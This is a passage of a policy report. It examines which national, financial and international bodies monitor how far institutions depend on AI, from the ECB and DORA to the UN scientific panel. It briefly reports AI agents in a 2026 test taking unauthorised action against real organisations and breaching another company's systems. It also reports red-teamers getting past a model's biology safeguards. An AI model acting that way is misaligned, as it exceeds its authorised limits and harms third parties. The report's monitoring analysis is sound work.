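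The Commerce Department also asked CAISI to assess the adoption of foreign AI systems, in order to find security flaws and foreign influence in rivals' models and to follow international competition. This task would not cover American hospitals' reliance on an American model, even if every hospital relied on the same one. In July 2026 CAISI and the UK institute published a joint evaluation of the ability of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, to carry out cyberattacks.

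NIST has suggested ways of classifying agents' tools that a monitor could use, for instance by how far an agent can use its own discretion and whether its actions are reversible. Such a scheme would help separate light from heavy delegation, but somebody would have to apply it to real workplaces and count the results.

Elsewhere in the US government, reliance on AI companies has become a procurement issue. MyChesCo's *Trump Orders Faster AI Deployment Across U.S. Military, Intelligence Agencies* describes a presidential memorandum that directs national security agencies to adopt AI faster and to broaden their access to models from several vendors, so that they depend less on any one. An agency that did both would be less vulnerable to one company's failure but would hand over more of its work to AI.

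The Super Intelligence Force is newer and has a wider subject. President Trump announced it on 4 October 2026 and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026). The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) reports that it is to coordinate federal efforts so that the US leads in AI, and that Trump had not said what powers it would have.

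A report on risks and opportunities could include a chapter on dependence. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists the groups that the Force will consult, including consumers, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure. The operators could explain which services they can no longer run by hand. But early signs suggest that the Force will focus on security. Stan reported on 16 October, in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026), that the Force has told AI companies to report incidents and warned that it will not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility". Incident reports would not capture a slow loss of skills. The deadline falls in early 2027, and one report cannot show whether dependence is growing.

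The Justice Department has a separate body with almost the same name. Bonk (2026), in *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force*, describes its job as preventing "bad actors at home or abroad" from manipulating the technology. That is a task for prosecutors and has little to do with dependence on AI.

### Japan and South Korea

Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 created an AI Strategy Headquarters in the cabinet, which includes every minister, is led by the prime minister and prepares a national AI plan. The Act also requires the government to study trends in AI development and use, and to analyse cases in which improper use has harmed people's rights. The study of trends could cover dependence, and the headquarters can reach every sector through its ministers. However, the law mainly aims to increase the use of AI, which the government considers too low in Japan.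 Companies are expected to cooperate, but the Act sets no penalties if they refuse.

South Korea's AI Basic Act has applied since 22 January 2026. It provides for a national committee under the president to decide on AI policy and an institute to research AI safety. The science ministry must draw up a plan every three years that deals with how AI changes areas such as education, work, the economy and culture. The ministry also compiles surveys and statistics on AI.

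On paper, South Korea therefore has some of what the UK institute lacks: a statute, a fixed cycle and official statistics linked to policy. A future plan could include a measure of how many organisations would be able to take their work back from AI. But the Act does not require this, and a ministry responsible for building up the AI industry may not be eager to do it.

### Why security comes first

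The UK institute says it looks for risks that meet three conditions: they could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, the most advanced AI capabilities make them worse, and a government research body is well placed to reduce them. Weapons and cyberattacks meet all three. The institute can test a model for these risks before its release, while the developer can still add protections or delay.

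Such tests also produce clear results. The institute's researchers tried to get two models, released six months apart, to answer dangerous questions about biology. They got past the older model's safeguards in 10 minutes but needed more than seven hours for the newer one. A developer can act on that result within weeks, whereas it would take years to establish that civil servants had become worse at drafting, and no single company could fix the problem.

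The danger also justifies the attention. In 2026, during one of the institute's routine cyber tests, AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. After that, a government that had moved its few specialists from this work to surveys of office skills would have struggled to defend the choice.

The AI Now Institute's *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* linked the 2025 change of name to the government's growing interest in using frontier AI for defence, and warned that the models' own vulnerabilities threaten national security. On that view, a security institute should study the state's reliance on AI as well as its enemies' use of it.

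Peter Wallich, a former member of the institute's staff, says in GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* that small gaps do not look like a problem until they add up, and that they could lead to a gradual loss of visibility and control as AI becomes part of more processes. Testing models before release cannot detect this loss.

The argument for focusing on security is convincing for one institute with a limited budget. It is a weaker reason to leave dependence unmonitored, because that work needs statisticians, labour economists and auditors who can visit a benefits agency, rather than specialists in viruses or hacking. The institute's preference for harms it can feasibly track is also a drawback, since dependence is hard to track partly because nobody has collected the same figures for several years. Those figures will not exist later unless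 an institution starts collecting them before the method is ready.

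## Who watches shared reliance on AI in finance, and where does their authority stop?

Central banks and financial stability bodies watch shared reliance on AI in finance. Unlike most AI offices and institutes, they have a lasting task to look for weaknesses in a whole system. Economists call this work macroprudential because it concerns the stability of the system, not just the soundness of each firm. In the EU, financial regulators also know which technology companies banks buy from, and they can inspect the most important ones. Their authority is limited to finance, so it does not cover a hospital, court or school that relies on the same AI model as a bank.

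### How a shared model could spread trouble

Financial firms can harm each other without dealing with each other, because one firm's sales lower the value of what the others own. For example, ten investment funds might each hold €10 billion of the same shares, in a market where every €1 billion of sales lowers the price by 1%. One fund selling 5% of its holding would lower the price by 0.5%, but if all ten followed the same model's advice and sold 5% at once, the price would fall by 5%.

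Investors who bought with borrowed money may then have to sell too. If each 1% fall forces another €0.5 billion of sales, the first fall of 5% causes a second of 2.5%, then one of 1.25%, and so on:

total fall = 5% ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 10%

With forced sales of €0.9 billion for each 1%, the same formula gives a fall of 50%. The model's advice may have been good for any one fund acting alone.

Funds that use the same language model will not necessarily all sell together. Digital Watch's *European Central Bank examines systemic risks linked to AI-driven finance* describes simulated markets in which researchers compared two kinds of AI trader. Agents based on large language models were less coordinated than some systems trained by reinforcement learning, which learn by trial and error, but also less predictable. This gives supervisors little comfort, because unpredictable traders are also hard to plan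 for and a simulated market leaves out much of what happens in a real one.

Losses from a shared error in lending would build up more slowly. Twenty banks might use one credit-scoring model that estimates restaurants' risk of default at 2% a year when it is really 5%. If each bank has lent restaurants €1 billion and recovers nothing from those that default, the banks together expect to lose €400 million a year but actually lose €1 billion. With 20 different models, some banks would probably have been more cautious, although tests suggest that different language models often make the same mistakes. If the shared model instead overestimates the risk, a restaurant it wrongly rejects cannot get a loan from any of the 20 banks.

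When a bank's AI fraud-detection system stops working, the bank has to hold payments or let them through unchecked, which could cause trouble within minutes. Its customers could pay from an account at another bank, unless the same outage has hit that bank too.

Banks can also lose out when others decide who gets access to an AI model. Raconteur reports that the British government's AI adviser called UK banks' restricted access to Anthropic's Mythos model a wake-up call. This was an early warning about suppliers' power more than a case of dependence, because a bank that never had a model hasn't lost the ability to work without it.

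### What the European Central Bank found

The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, has studied these risks for some years. In *The rise of artificial intelligence*, Leitner, Singh and colleagues (2024) wrote that if financial firms used AI widely and bought it from a few suppliers, operational risk could increase, some suppliers could become too big to fail, and firms might increasingly follow the same strategies.

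The ECB returned to the subject on 18 November 2026 with *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry* (Weistroffer, 2026), which examined AI adoption in finance and the wider economy. According to *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (EconoTimes, 2026), the study found that banks and asset managers increasingly use AI for credit scoring, fraud detection and managing portfolios. They can face a shared risk even when they use the technology for different tasks. If a bank screens payments and a fund picks shares with the same model, a fault in that model would affect both on the same day.

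The study combined recent surveys with evidence from banks and investment funds:

- The share of EU enterprises using AI rose by around 6.5 percentage points between 2024 and 2025.
- In US surveys, firms in finance, professional services, and information technology and communications used AI more than manufacturers did.
- On Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot service, automation made up 39% of task-oriented interactions in August 2025, up from 27% in January.

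According to the study, the survey results are not directly comparable. Of the three, the Claude.ai figures come closest to measuring delegation, but they were more than a year old when the study appeared. Even a central bank with legal powers over banks had to get them from an AI developer.

Financial firms rely directly on a concentrated group of AI model and cloud providers. They are also exposed through their customers, such as when a bank has lent to a translation agency that loses its business to AI. The study developed an indicator of companies' exposure to AI's opportunities and risks, and found that a sizeable share were exposed, mainly in information technology and finance. It recommended that authorities collect better information on how firms use AI, supervise critical providers more closely, and update market safeguards and their own skills and tools.

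The ECB therefore looks well beyond banks, but mainly to see how the rest of the economy could harm them. If a private hospital could no longer operate without AI, this would matter to a financial stability study once the hospital was at risk of defaulting on a loan, but any harm to patients would be another body's responsibility.

The study is a chapter in the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026). In the foreword, ECB vice-president Boris Vujčić writes that "heavy reliance on a small cluster of third-party providers" increases operational risk for public authorities as well as private firms. This nearly describes correlated reliance across society, but it is one remark in a review whose stated goal is to promote financial stability.

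Much of the review's other material on AI is about investment in the technology. The review warns that share prices depend on very ambitious earnings expectations and that AI-related firms are taking on more debt. Investors could lose heavily on AI shares even if no organisation depended on AI. A market crash would also expose banks' dependence on AI if it bankrupted a provider whose model they could not replace.

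### How AI fits the known sources of financial crises

The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) monitors the EU's financial system as a whole. Its scientific advisers wrote the most systematic account of AI from any of these bodies. *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, 2025) compares the features of AI with five known sources of financial crises.

| Source of systemic risk | Ordinary example | What AI could add |
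|---|---|---|
| Liquidity mismatch | Depositors can withdraw at once, but the bank has lent their money for years | Investors discover a flaw in a widely used model and rush to sell |
| Common exposure | Many banks hold similar mortgages | Many firms follow the same model's advice |
| Interconnectedness | One firm's default causes losses at others | A few AI providers become hubs for the whole system |
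| Lack of substitutes | Two card networks handle most retail payments | Customers cannot easily change AI provider |
| Leverage | Borrowing magnifies booms and busts | Firms react to news in similar ways, and faster |

The paper lists 11 existing features of AI and marks which of the five sources each could create or make worse. The difficulty of monitoring complex AI systems affects all five. Concentration among providers and the use of similar models each affect four. AI's untested legal status affects one, because a court ruling could disable a provider with few substitutes.

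These counts do not measure danger, and Cecchetti and colleagues acknowledge that a feature linked to two sources could do more harm than one linked to four. They also note that the available data were already old. In a spring 2023 European Banking Authority survey of 85 banks, most neither used AI for the listed tasks nor planned to soon. The paper appeared in December 2025, after more than two years of rapid adoption.

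The list ends with two possible future developments, self-aware AI that people can no longer control and complete reliance, in which people depend on AI so much that they are "no longer capable of doing tasks" themselves. Such reliance could have long-lasting consequences for society even if AI behaves ethically, according to the paper. A footnote identifies the mechanism as deskilling, which can happen whether AI replaces workers or assists them. Deskilling is similar to the decay that Šucha describes in institutions.

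The executive summary calls the possible result "extreme societal dependency". (Google's AI tool NotebookLM drafted the summary, and Cecchetti and colleagues edited it extensively.) According to the paper, if finance relied completely on AI, AI providers' preferences would determine how much risk the financial system took and how easily firms could replace one another, and those preferences might differ from what is best for society.

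The rest of the paper barely discusses complete reliance. Its policy section links market failures, such as weak competition and unequal access to information, only to the 11 existing features. It proposes remedies for overreliance on AI as it is now, but no way to measure how close a society has come to complete reliance. In a shorter policy note from the same project, Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues mention complete reliance in only one sentence, about the financial system.

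### The remedies and their limits

Cecchetti and colleagues propose a combination of competition policy, consumer protection and changes to financial rules:

- Regulators would adjust how much capital and easily sold assets banks must hold, to allow for faster withdrawals and more frequent cyberattacks.
- Exchanges would make wider use of circuit breakers, which halt trading when a price moves too far.
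- Financial products would carry labels explaining when and how they use AI.
- AI providers would need "skin in the game", meaning that they would bear some of the losses if things went wrong.
- Financial firms would have to prove that they understood the AI they used.
- Supervisors would get more staff and computing resources, and authorities in different countries would share them.

Some of these would help with the ten funds. A circuit breaker could stop trading after the first 5% fall, giving people time to ask whether the model had made a mistake. Extra capital would help the 20 banks absorb their losses on restaurants. Neither would restore a fraud-detection system during an outage or help a bank whose staff no longer know how to assess a loan.

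The paper describes existing tools as "likely sufficient" after some recalibration. But it says that concentration among AI providers and the use of similar models may require fundamental changes beyond the current rules for financial firms. Its assessment is therefore more convincing for familiar dangers that AI speeds up, such as bank runs, than for shared reliance on the same providers or similar models.

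Making AI providers bear losses presents a similar difficulty. Cecchetti and colleagues say that EU macroprudential authorities cannot regulate AI providers, which are not financial institutions and are mostly based outside the EU. Lawmakers would have to decide who is legally responsible when an AI system causes harm, then give some authority the power to collect payment.

### What other authorities measure

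The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates the work of finance ministries, central banks and regulators from the world's largest economies. Altiorem's *The financial stability implications of artificial intelligence* summarises the FSB's 2024 report, which named dependence on outside providers, correlated markets and cyber weaknesses among the main risks. An FSB follow-up in October 2025 suggested indicators for monitoring AI adoption and these vulnerabilities, with the supply of generative AI as a case study. It found that most authorities were at an early stage of monitoring, lacked common definitions and comparable data, and struggled to judge how critical a given AI service was. The FSB can recommend improvements, but it cannot order a government or company to supply data.

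The Bank of England has some of the more useful indicators of shared reliance. In 2024 it and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed financial firms, and 118 replied. Three-quarters already used AI, and about a third of their uses of AI came from outside companies. When firms named their suppliers, the top three in each category accounted for 73% of mentions for cloud services, 44% for models and 33% for data.

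The survey also asked firms how much each use of AI mattered to their business. They rated 62% of uses as low importance and 16% as high. These ratings help distinguish a system that approves loans from an assistant that tidies emails, which ordinary adoption surveys cannot do. But firms rated their own uses, and the supplier percentages count only how often firms named a company. A bank that runs its whole loan business on one model therefore adds no more to a supplier's percentage than a bank that is trying the model out.

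Those figures are two years old. Eurofi's *How Artificial Intelligence is being used in UK financial services* (2026) reports that many firms no longer treat AI as a marginal activity and are working out how to build it into live, core processes. In April 2025 the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which has a legal duty to identify and reduce risks to the financial system, set out four areas to watch: AI in lending and insurance decisions, AI in markets, reliance on AI suppliers, and cyberattacks.

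In the US, the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) brings together the main financial regulators under the Treasury secretary. It first named AI as a vulnerability in its 2023 annual report. In December 2025 it announced a working group to monitor the risks AI poses to the financial system and look for ways AI could strengthen it. The council gets most of its information from its member agencies and a research office in the Treasury, so what it can see depends on what they collect.

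### From watching banks to inspecting their suppliers

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, helps authorities find the suppliers that banks share. Banks, insurers and other financial firms covered by the law must each keep a register of their contracts for technology services. The register must also list important subcontractors for critical functions. If a bank buys a loan-assessment product from a small software company, the register may therefore show which company runs the underlying model.

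ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) describes how the EU's authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets collected the data from these registers and applied DORA's criteria to find critical suppliers. According to PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers*, they considered how important each supplier was to the system, how easily firms could replace it, how concentrated the market was and what services it provided.

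EU regulators published their first list of critical ICT third-party providers under DORA in November 2025, with 19 companies. TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA* names Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, alongside data-centre operators, telecoms companies and specialist financial technology firms. PayTechLaw also mentions Deutsche Telekom, Oracle and SAP. Amazon, Google and Microsoft develop AI models, but the list included no specialist AI developer such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Mistral.

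Specialist AI developers may soon come under direct supervision. Officials at a meeting in Paris on 2 December 2026 indicated that they expect this, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). Seyfferth (2026) reported the same expectation in *EU-Aufseher erwarten direkte Finanzaufsicht für KI-Firmen* and advised banks' suppliers on what to check. DORA already allows direct supervision, because a developer that supplies AI as a technology service can be critical whether banks use it directly or through a subcontractor.

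Many banks use AI models through a cloud company, so authorities can already inspect part of the supply chain. They can ask a designated cloud provider how it would keep a model running if a data centre failed. They have less authority over a developer that trains the model elsewhere, changes its behaviour in an update or decides to retire it.

One of the three EU authorities acts as lead overseer for each critical supplier. It can demand information, carry out inspections and make recommendations. If a supplier refuses to cooperate, the overseer can impose daily penalties of up to 1% of the supplier's average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. A supplier with annual turnover of €36.5 billion, or €100 million a day, could have to pay up to €1 million a day, or roughly €180 million over six months.

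The penalties apply to suppliers that don't cooperate with an investigation. A supplier can decline to follow a recommendation if it explains why, and national supervisors can then, as a last resort, order banks to stop using that supplier. The more banks depend on the supplier, the weaker this threat is, because the order could interrupt the services it was meant to protect.

Oversight is also harder because many of the suppliers are American. Clancy and Pielichata (2026), in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list*, report doubts about how much control regulators will have over cloud providers, even though the list includes some EU subsidiaries. Banks may use a critical supplier from outside the EU only if it sets up an EU subsidiary within a year of being designated. European officials can visit the subsidiary, but engineers at headquarters may still make the important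 decisions.

Cecchetti and colleagues see a more basic gap. They write that DORA covers critical suppliers only for their cloud computing and aims at resilience, without considering the systemic risks that suppliers create. Their description of its coverage is too narrow, since the list of critical suppliers also includes telecoms companies. Their point about systemic risk is stronger. An overseer can check that a model stays online and secure, but DORA is poorly suited to a case like the ten funds, whose model worked without interruption and gave them all the same advice.

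Early incident data support the focus on suppliers. Walker's *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows* (2026) reports that the first annual report under DORA found that third parties caused a third of technology failures. EconoTimes' *ECB Warns Cyber Incidents at Tech Providers Could Hit Euro Area Banks* (2026) reports an ECB figure of around one in five for cyber incidents at euro area banks. The two figures cover different incidents and firms, and both concern technology suppliers in general, so they cannot show how often AI was the cause.

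The UK has a similar regime for what it calls critical third parties. Under a 2023 law, the Treasury can designate a supplier if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The Bank of England and the financial regulators can then make binding rules for the supplier's services to financial firms, which is a stronger power than issuing recommendations under DORA. Their rules took effect in January 2025, but the Treasury had still not designated any company by January 2026, when a committee of MPs complained about the delay. Until the Treasury designates an AI developer, regulators can influence that developer only by putting pressure on the banks that use its products.

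### Where authority ends

Financial authorities come close to meeting two of the four conditions for a mandate to monitor dependence. They must report regularly on risks to the financial system, and DORA's registers give them data on who relies on whom. They fall short on reach because they cover only one sector, and they fall partly short on subject even within finance.

These regimes mostly address dependence on a supplier. DORA requires financial firms to have exit plans for technology services that support critical functions, so a bank must know how it would manage without its AI provider. But the plan can be to move to another AI provider or to run a model on the bank's own computers, which protects the bank if one company fails but leaves it just as dependent on AI. A bank could dismiss every loan officer who can assess an application unaided and still have an acceptable exit plan.

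Suppose a developer's model has 10,000 institutional customers in the EU: 600 financial firms and 9,400 hospitals, courts, schools and town halls. The registers would list only the 600 financial firms. If the authorities designated the developer, they could ask how it would serve those firms in an emergency. The hospitals have duties under EU cybersecurity law, including for the security of their suppliers, but that law does not create a register of contracts like DORA's.

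Some of the benefits would reach everyone. If the overseer persuaded the developer to add a second data centre, hospitals would have fewer outages too. But supervising one sector could also leave the others worse off. Suppose the developer has 10,000 customers, 600 of them financial firms, and backup capacity for 1,000 during an outage. If all customers were treated equally, each would have a 10% chance of service. If the developer had promised its financial overseer that financial firms come first, all 600 would keep working, and the other 9,400 customers would each have about a 4% chance of getting one of the remaining 400 places.

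Even an authority concerned only with banks would have reasons to look at the other 9,400. Cecchetti and colleagues point out that a failure in an AI system running an energy grid or telecoms network could stop digital payments and trading, and quickly cause a financial crisis. Authorities can warn of that danger in a financial stability report, but they cannot tell from a bank's register which AI model its electricity company relies on, because the register lists what the bank itself buys.

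## Do international scientific assessments of AI track dependence?

International scientific assessments of AI review research on dependence but do not measure dependence themselves. The two main ones are the reports of a United Nations panel and the *International AI Safety Report*, which the British government commissioned. They can cover hospitals, courts and schools as well as banks, but they can only draw on existing research. In 2026 both found that evidence on AI's long-term effects on people is scarce.

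### What the UN panel has to do

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI on 26 August 2025 with resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The resolution provides for 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity for three years and assess AI's opportunities, risks and impacts by "synthesizing and analysing existing research". They must publish one summary report a year, which may inform policy but not prescribe it, and they can add thematic briefs when they consider them necessary. Military AI is outside their remit, so they could not examine an army's reliance on AI.

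The panel presents its report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual UN meeting of up to two days. It can also update the General Assembly up to twice a year. A United Nations (2026) transcript records one such briefing on 19 June 2026.

Of the four conditions for a mandate to monitor dependence, the panel comes closest to meeting the condition on reach, since it covers every civilian sector in every country. Its subject is broad enough to include dependence, but the resolution does not name dependence, so members can address it one year and drop it the next. They must report every year but need not report on the same topics, and they have no power to demand data.

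The panel's continuation is also not guaranteed, although the United Nations' *FAQ* calls it a "standing" mechanism. Under the resolution, the General Assembly "may" consider and decide on its continuation during the planned 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 agreement on digital cooperation. The panel relies on existing UN resources and voluntary contributions. Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund supported its first report, and the panel's secretariat writes that the members could not have done their work without such help.

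### Can a review of research give early warning?

The FAQ also describes the panel as an "early-warning system". A flood warning system measures water levels, and usually someone is responsible for acting when they rise. The panel has no comparable means of measurement, and because it is not a regulator, no one is required to act on its findings.

The panel's members therefore learn of a problem only after other researchers have studied it and published the results. Suppose caseworkers at benefits agencies start to lose their skills in 2027. A research team might test them in 2028 and 2029, find a decline and publish it in 2030. The panel could then include the finding in its 2031 report, four years after the decline began, but it would have no finding to include if no team had run the tests.

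The panel recognises that governments may get clear evidence about AI only after their chance to act on it has passed, according to the United Nations (2026) announcement of the panel's first report.

By pooling results, a review can give an earlier warning than any of the studies it draws on. Suppose five teams each test staff at a different hospital, and each estimates that accuracy without AI has fallen by 4 points, with a standard error of 3 points. Any one of these results could easily be due to chance. If a review panel averages all five, the standard error falls to 3 ÷ √5, or about 1.3 points. A fall of 4 points is then about three standard errors from zero, which chance would rarely produce. The panel could therefore justify a warning that no single team could, provided that all five had measured the same thing in the same way.

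The panel can also work quickly. The United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) describes the panel's first thematic brief, published on 21 September 2026, about an incident that summer in which AI agents under test breached another company's systems. The brief took months at most. But the members knew what to investigate because the incident was already public, and a slow loss of skills might never produce such an incident.

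### What the panel's first report found

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met in March 2026, wrote its first report over the next three months, and published it on 1 July. The *Preliminary Report* covers seven areas, including science, the economy, human rights and governance. It discusses dependence most in connection with the concentration of AI companies.

A single company has 80% or more of the world market at several steps of the AI supply chain, including ASML in machines for making advanced chips, TSMC in chip production and Nvidia in chip design. The three largest companies reportedly have more than 60% of the market for cloud services, and likewise for access to foundation models. In 2025 American institutions produced 59 notable AI models, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13. About 91% of notable models came from private companies, which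 therefore decide many questions about safeguards and access.

These figures are useful for studying correlated reliance, but they describe who makes AI, not how many ministries or hospitals use each model or which of them could manage without it. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) mostly uses "dependence" to mean countries' reliance on foreign systems they cannot build, inspect or fully adapt. It also uses the word for people's emotional attachment to chatbots.

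The panel comes closest to addressing cumulative dependence in a short passage about countries' capacity to govern AI. Standard measures of capacity count investments, training programmes and institutions. The panel argues that using AI also affects capacity, because it affects people's skills and can lead to overreliance. To measure this, a government would have to find out what its officials could still do after years of working with AI. The panel supports its argument with three papers, one on students' learning, one on how people acquire skills when they use AI, and one on doctors who perform colonoscopies, but none of them follows a whole institution.

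The report describes the experiment, in which nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye practised mathematics with different kinds of help. Those with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better in practice than students without AI, and those with a tutoring system designed to give hints did 127% better. In a later assessment, however, the students who had relied on the ordinary chatbot underperformed. The tutoring system reduced this harm.

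This is close to the comparison Šucha proposes for institutions, which scores work done with AI separately from what people have learned to do themselves. It also suggests that dependence varies with a product's design, which a count of users would not show. But the students were still learning mathematics, and experienced staff might lose a skill more slowly than beginners fail to acquire it.

The panel finds that human oversight is "not operationalized as a measurable requirement". There are no agreed expectations for when a person should be able to intervene, whether they can reverse what an AI system has done, and who is accountable. The panel adds that placing a human reviewer at the end of a process, or at every step, does not automatically improve the results.

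This would be a practical problem for anyone monitoring dependence. Suppose officials at each of two ministries sign 10,000 AI-drafted decisions but properly examine only 500. If one ministry counts signatures and the other counts properly examined decisions, the first will report 100% human oversight and the second 5%, even though their officials work in the same way.

Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects that the panel, apparently to be neutral, chose a definition of AI that leaves out the people who develop and train it. He credits the panel for one passage that traces harm mainly to decisions about how to design and deploy AI, but thinks much of the report undermines it. His criticism is about developers, but it also applies to the organisations that adopt AI. The panel writes that AI compresses adoption "from decades into months",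 but managers and ministers decide to adopt it, and some also decide to let experienced staff go. A record of dependence would have to include those decisions, because they are what a government could change.

### Snapshots of a long process

In its list of evidence gaps, the panel writes that research on AI's effects on individuals and groups provides snapshots, such as engagement figures, documented harms and case studies, "but not the cumulative trajectory". It adds that researchers poorly understand how individual use of AI leads to society-wide outcomes such as weaker social cohesion.

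That passage is about culture, autonomy and people's wellbeing, not how far institutions rely on AI. But research on institutions has the same weakness, because a single survey or case study cannot show whether a hospital is becoming less able to work without AI.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres told governments at the launch that "we can no longer say we did not know", according to UN News (2026). That is fair about the speed of AI progress, but a government could still say it did not know about cumulative dependence and cite the panel's own list of gaps.

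The panel expects AI's economic and social effects to remain hard to measure unless countries update their statistical systems and AI developers give them more access. It wants countries to be able to track productivity, jobs, wages, trade, company performance and how the gains are shared. The list omits whether organisations could still work without AI, so a country could follow the advice in full and still miss a growing dependence.

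### The International AI Safety Report

The other assessment grew out of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio, who now also co-chairs the UN panel, to lead it, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* page. An interim version appeared in May 2024 and the first full report in January 2025. The second, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), followed in February 2026 and covers evidence published before December 2025.

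For this edition, Bengio and colleagues narrowed the scope to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and left wider concerns, such as bias and privacy, to others, including the UN panel. But they kept a chapter on "systemic risks", which they define as those that result from "widespread deployment of highly capable general-purpose AI across society and the economy". They note in a footnote that the EU's AI Act uses the term differently. If 800 agencies gradually lost their caseworkers, that would be a fairly clear example of systemic risk under the report's definition, but it would be hard to fit under the Act's.

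The chapter has two parts, on work and on human autonomy (people's ability to form their own goals and act on them). The evidence on autonomy includes two studies directly relevant to dependence.

One is a clinical study in which doctors became worse at detecting tumours without AI after several months of using it. Bengio and colleagues put the decline at about 6%, but this seems to understate it. In the original study, by Budzyń and colleagues, doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies without AI before they started using it and in 22.4% afterwards, a fall of six percentage points, or about a fifth. The study compared two periods instead of assigning doctors at random, so differences between the patients may explain part of the fall. Still, it measured experienced professionals at their normal work, so it is some of the best available evidence that skills can decay within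 months.

In the other study, a randomised experiment, 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions, some of which were wrong. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort, or when they had a favourable view of AI. An official who has to rewrite a faulty draft from scratch has a similar reason to let it pass. But labelling data for an experiment has low stakes, and a caseworker accountable for a family's benefits may take more care.

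In the part on work, Bengio and colleagues warn about the supply of experienced staff. They cite national studies from Denmark and the US that found no effect of AI on overall employment. Other research found falling employment among young workers in the jobs most exposed to AI, and a British study found that highly exposed companies had slowed their hiring, especially for junior posts.

Most of this research relies on "exposure", an estimate of how many of a job's tasks AI could do, because data on actual use in each occupation are scarce. The report's comparison of AI adoption between countries, which puts the United Arab Emirates and Singapore above 50%, is based largely on anonymised data from Windows users. Microsoft published these figures, and public bodies have no equivalent.

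Bengio and colleagues name limited access to usage data and a lack of long-term evidence as key challenges for policymakers. Without more data and evidence, it is hard to tell whether people are briefly adjusting to a new tool or changing permanently.

The Safety Report also has a weaker institutional basis than the UN panel. Its mandate comes from a summit, and its secretariat consists of staff from the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a research institute in Quebec. If the British government stopped supporting it, no treaty or UN resolution would oblige another government to take over.

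### What climate scientists can draw on

The UK government's *First International AI Safety Report to inform discussions at AI Action Summit* names the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) as the report's inspiration. The IPCC, which two UN agencies founded in 1988, brings scientists together to assess what others have published, as the AI panels do. It does not measure the climate or carry out its own research.

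| | UN panel on AI | *International AI Safety Report* | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main reports | Every year | January 2025 and February 2026 | Every five to seven years |
| Who settles the text | The panel's members | The chair and writing team | Scientists; governments also approve the summary line by line |
| Regular measurements to draw on | Mostly AI capabilities, spending and adoption | Mostly AI capabilities and adoption | Temperature, greenhouse gases, sea level, ice and emissions |

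The IPCC is slower than the AI panels, and governments have more influence over its summaries. Its great advantage is that it can draw on public measurements that continue whether or not a report is due. Weather services share their observations through the UN's meteorological agency, and countries report their greenhouse gas emissions under a treaty. The best-known series comes from an observatory on Mauna Loa in Hawaii, where scientists have recorded a rise in atmospheric carbon dioxide from about 315 parts per million in 1958 to more than 420.

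The Mauna Loa record also shows why isolated measurements are not enough. Carbon dioxide rises and falls by about six parts per million every year as plants grow and decay, but the long-term rise is only two to three parts per million a year. A scientist who took one reading in May, near the annual peak, and another in September of the following year would wrongly conclude that the level was falling. Comparing two tests of staff skills can similarly mislead if the second test is easier or is given to different staff.

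The AI panels use a few regular data series, including benchmark scores and estimates of how long a task AI systems can complete, from research organisations such as Epoch AI and METR. These series mainly track what AI can do, and no comparable series tracks what people can still do without it. Even the number of AI users is uncertain because, as the UN panel notes, no provider publishes a comparable total across platforms.

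The comparison has limits. Carbon dioxide mixes through the atmosphere, so measurements on a single mountain can reveal a lot about the whole planet, but a test at a Danish benefits agency reveals almost nothing about reliance on AI at a Romanian hospital. A network measuring reliance on AI would therefore need many more sites, and its results would be harder to combine. Public funding also doesn't guarantee that measurements will continue without interruption. Budget cuts caused a gap in the Mauna Loa series in early 1964.

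The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026) draws a different lesson from climate science, arguing that such panels need both political legitimacy and scientific credibility, and lose authority without that balance. Tony Oweke, who wrote it, represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI. The UN does not review or approve the AI panel's findings, which protects the panel's independence but makes the findings easier for governments to dismiss than a text they had approved line by line.

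### Could the panels become monitors?

The UN panel could start tracking dependence without a new mandate, because it chooses the subjects of its own briefs. It could publish a brief on dependence and update the same tables every year. Statistical offices already publish the share of businesses that use AI, and researchers can cheaply test how often different models make the same mistakes. Collecting such figures would probably count as "analysing existing research".

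The panel has not announced such a brief. It plans to cover the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of AI governance, and may also cover particular sectors such as courts and financial markets. A later brief, on AI capacity-building, came out in November 2026. The UN Innovation Network's summary, *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, describes what countries need to benefit from AI, including expertise, suitable data and effective institutions. Some of the same experts could work on the separate question of what countries need to keep in case AI fails.

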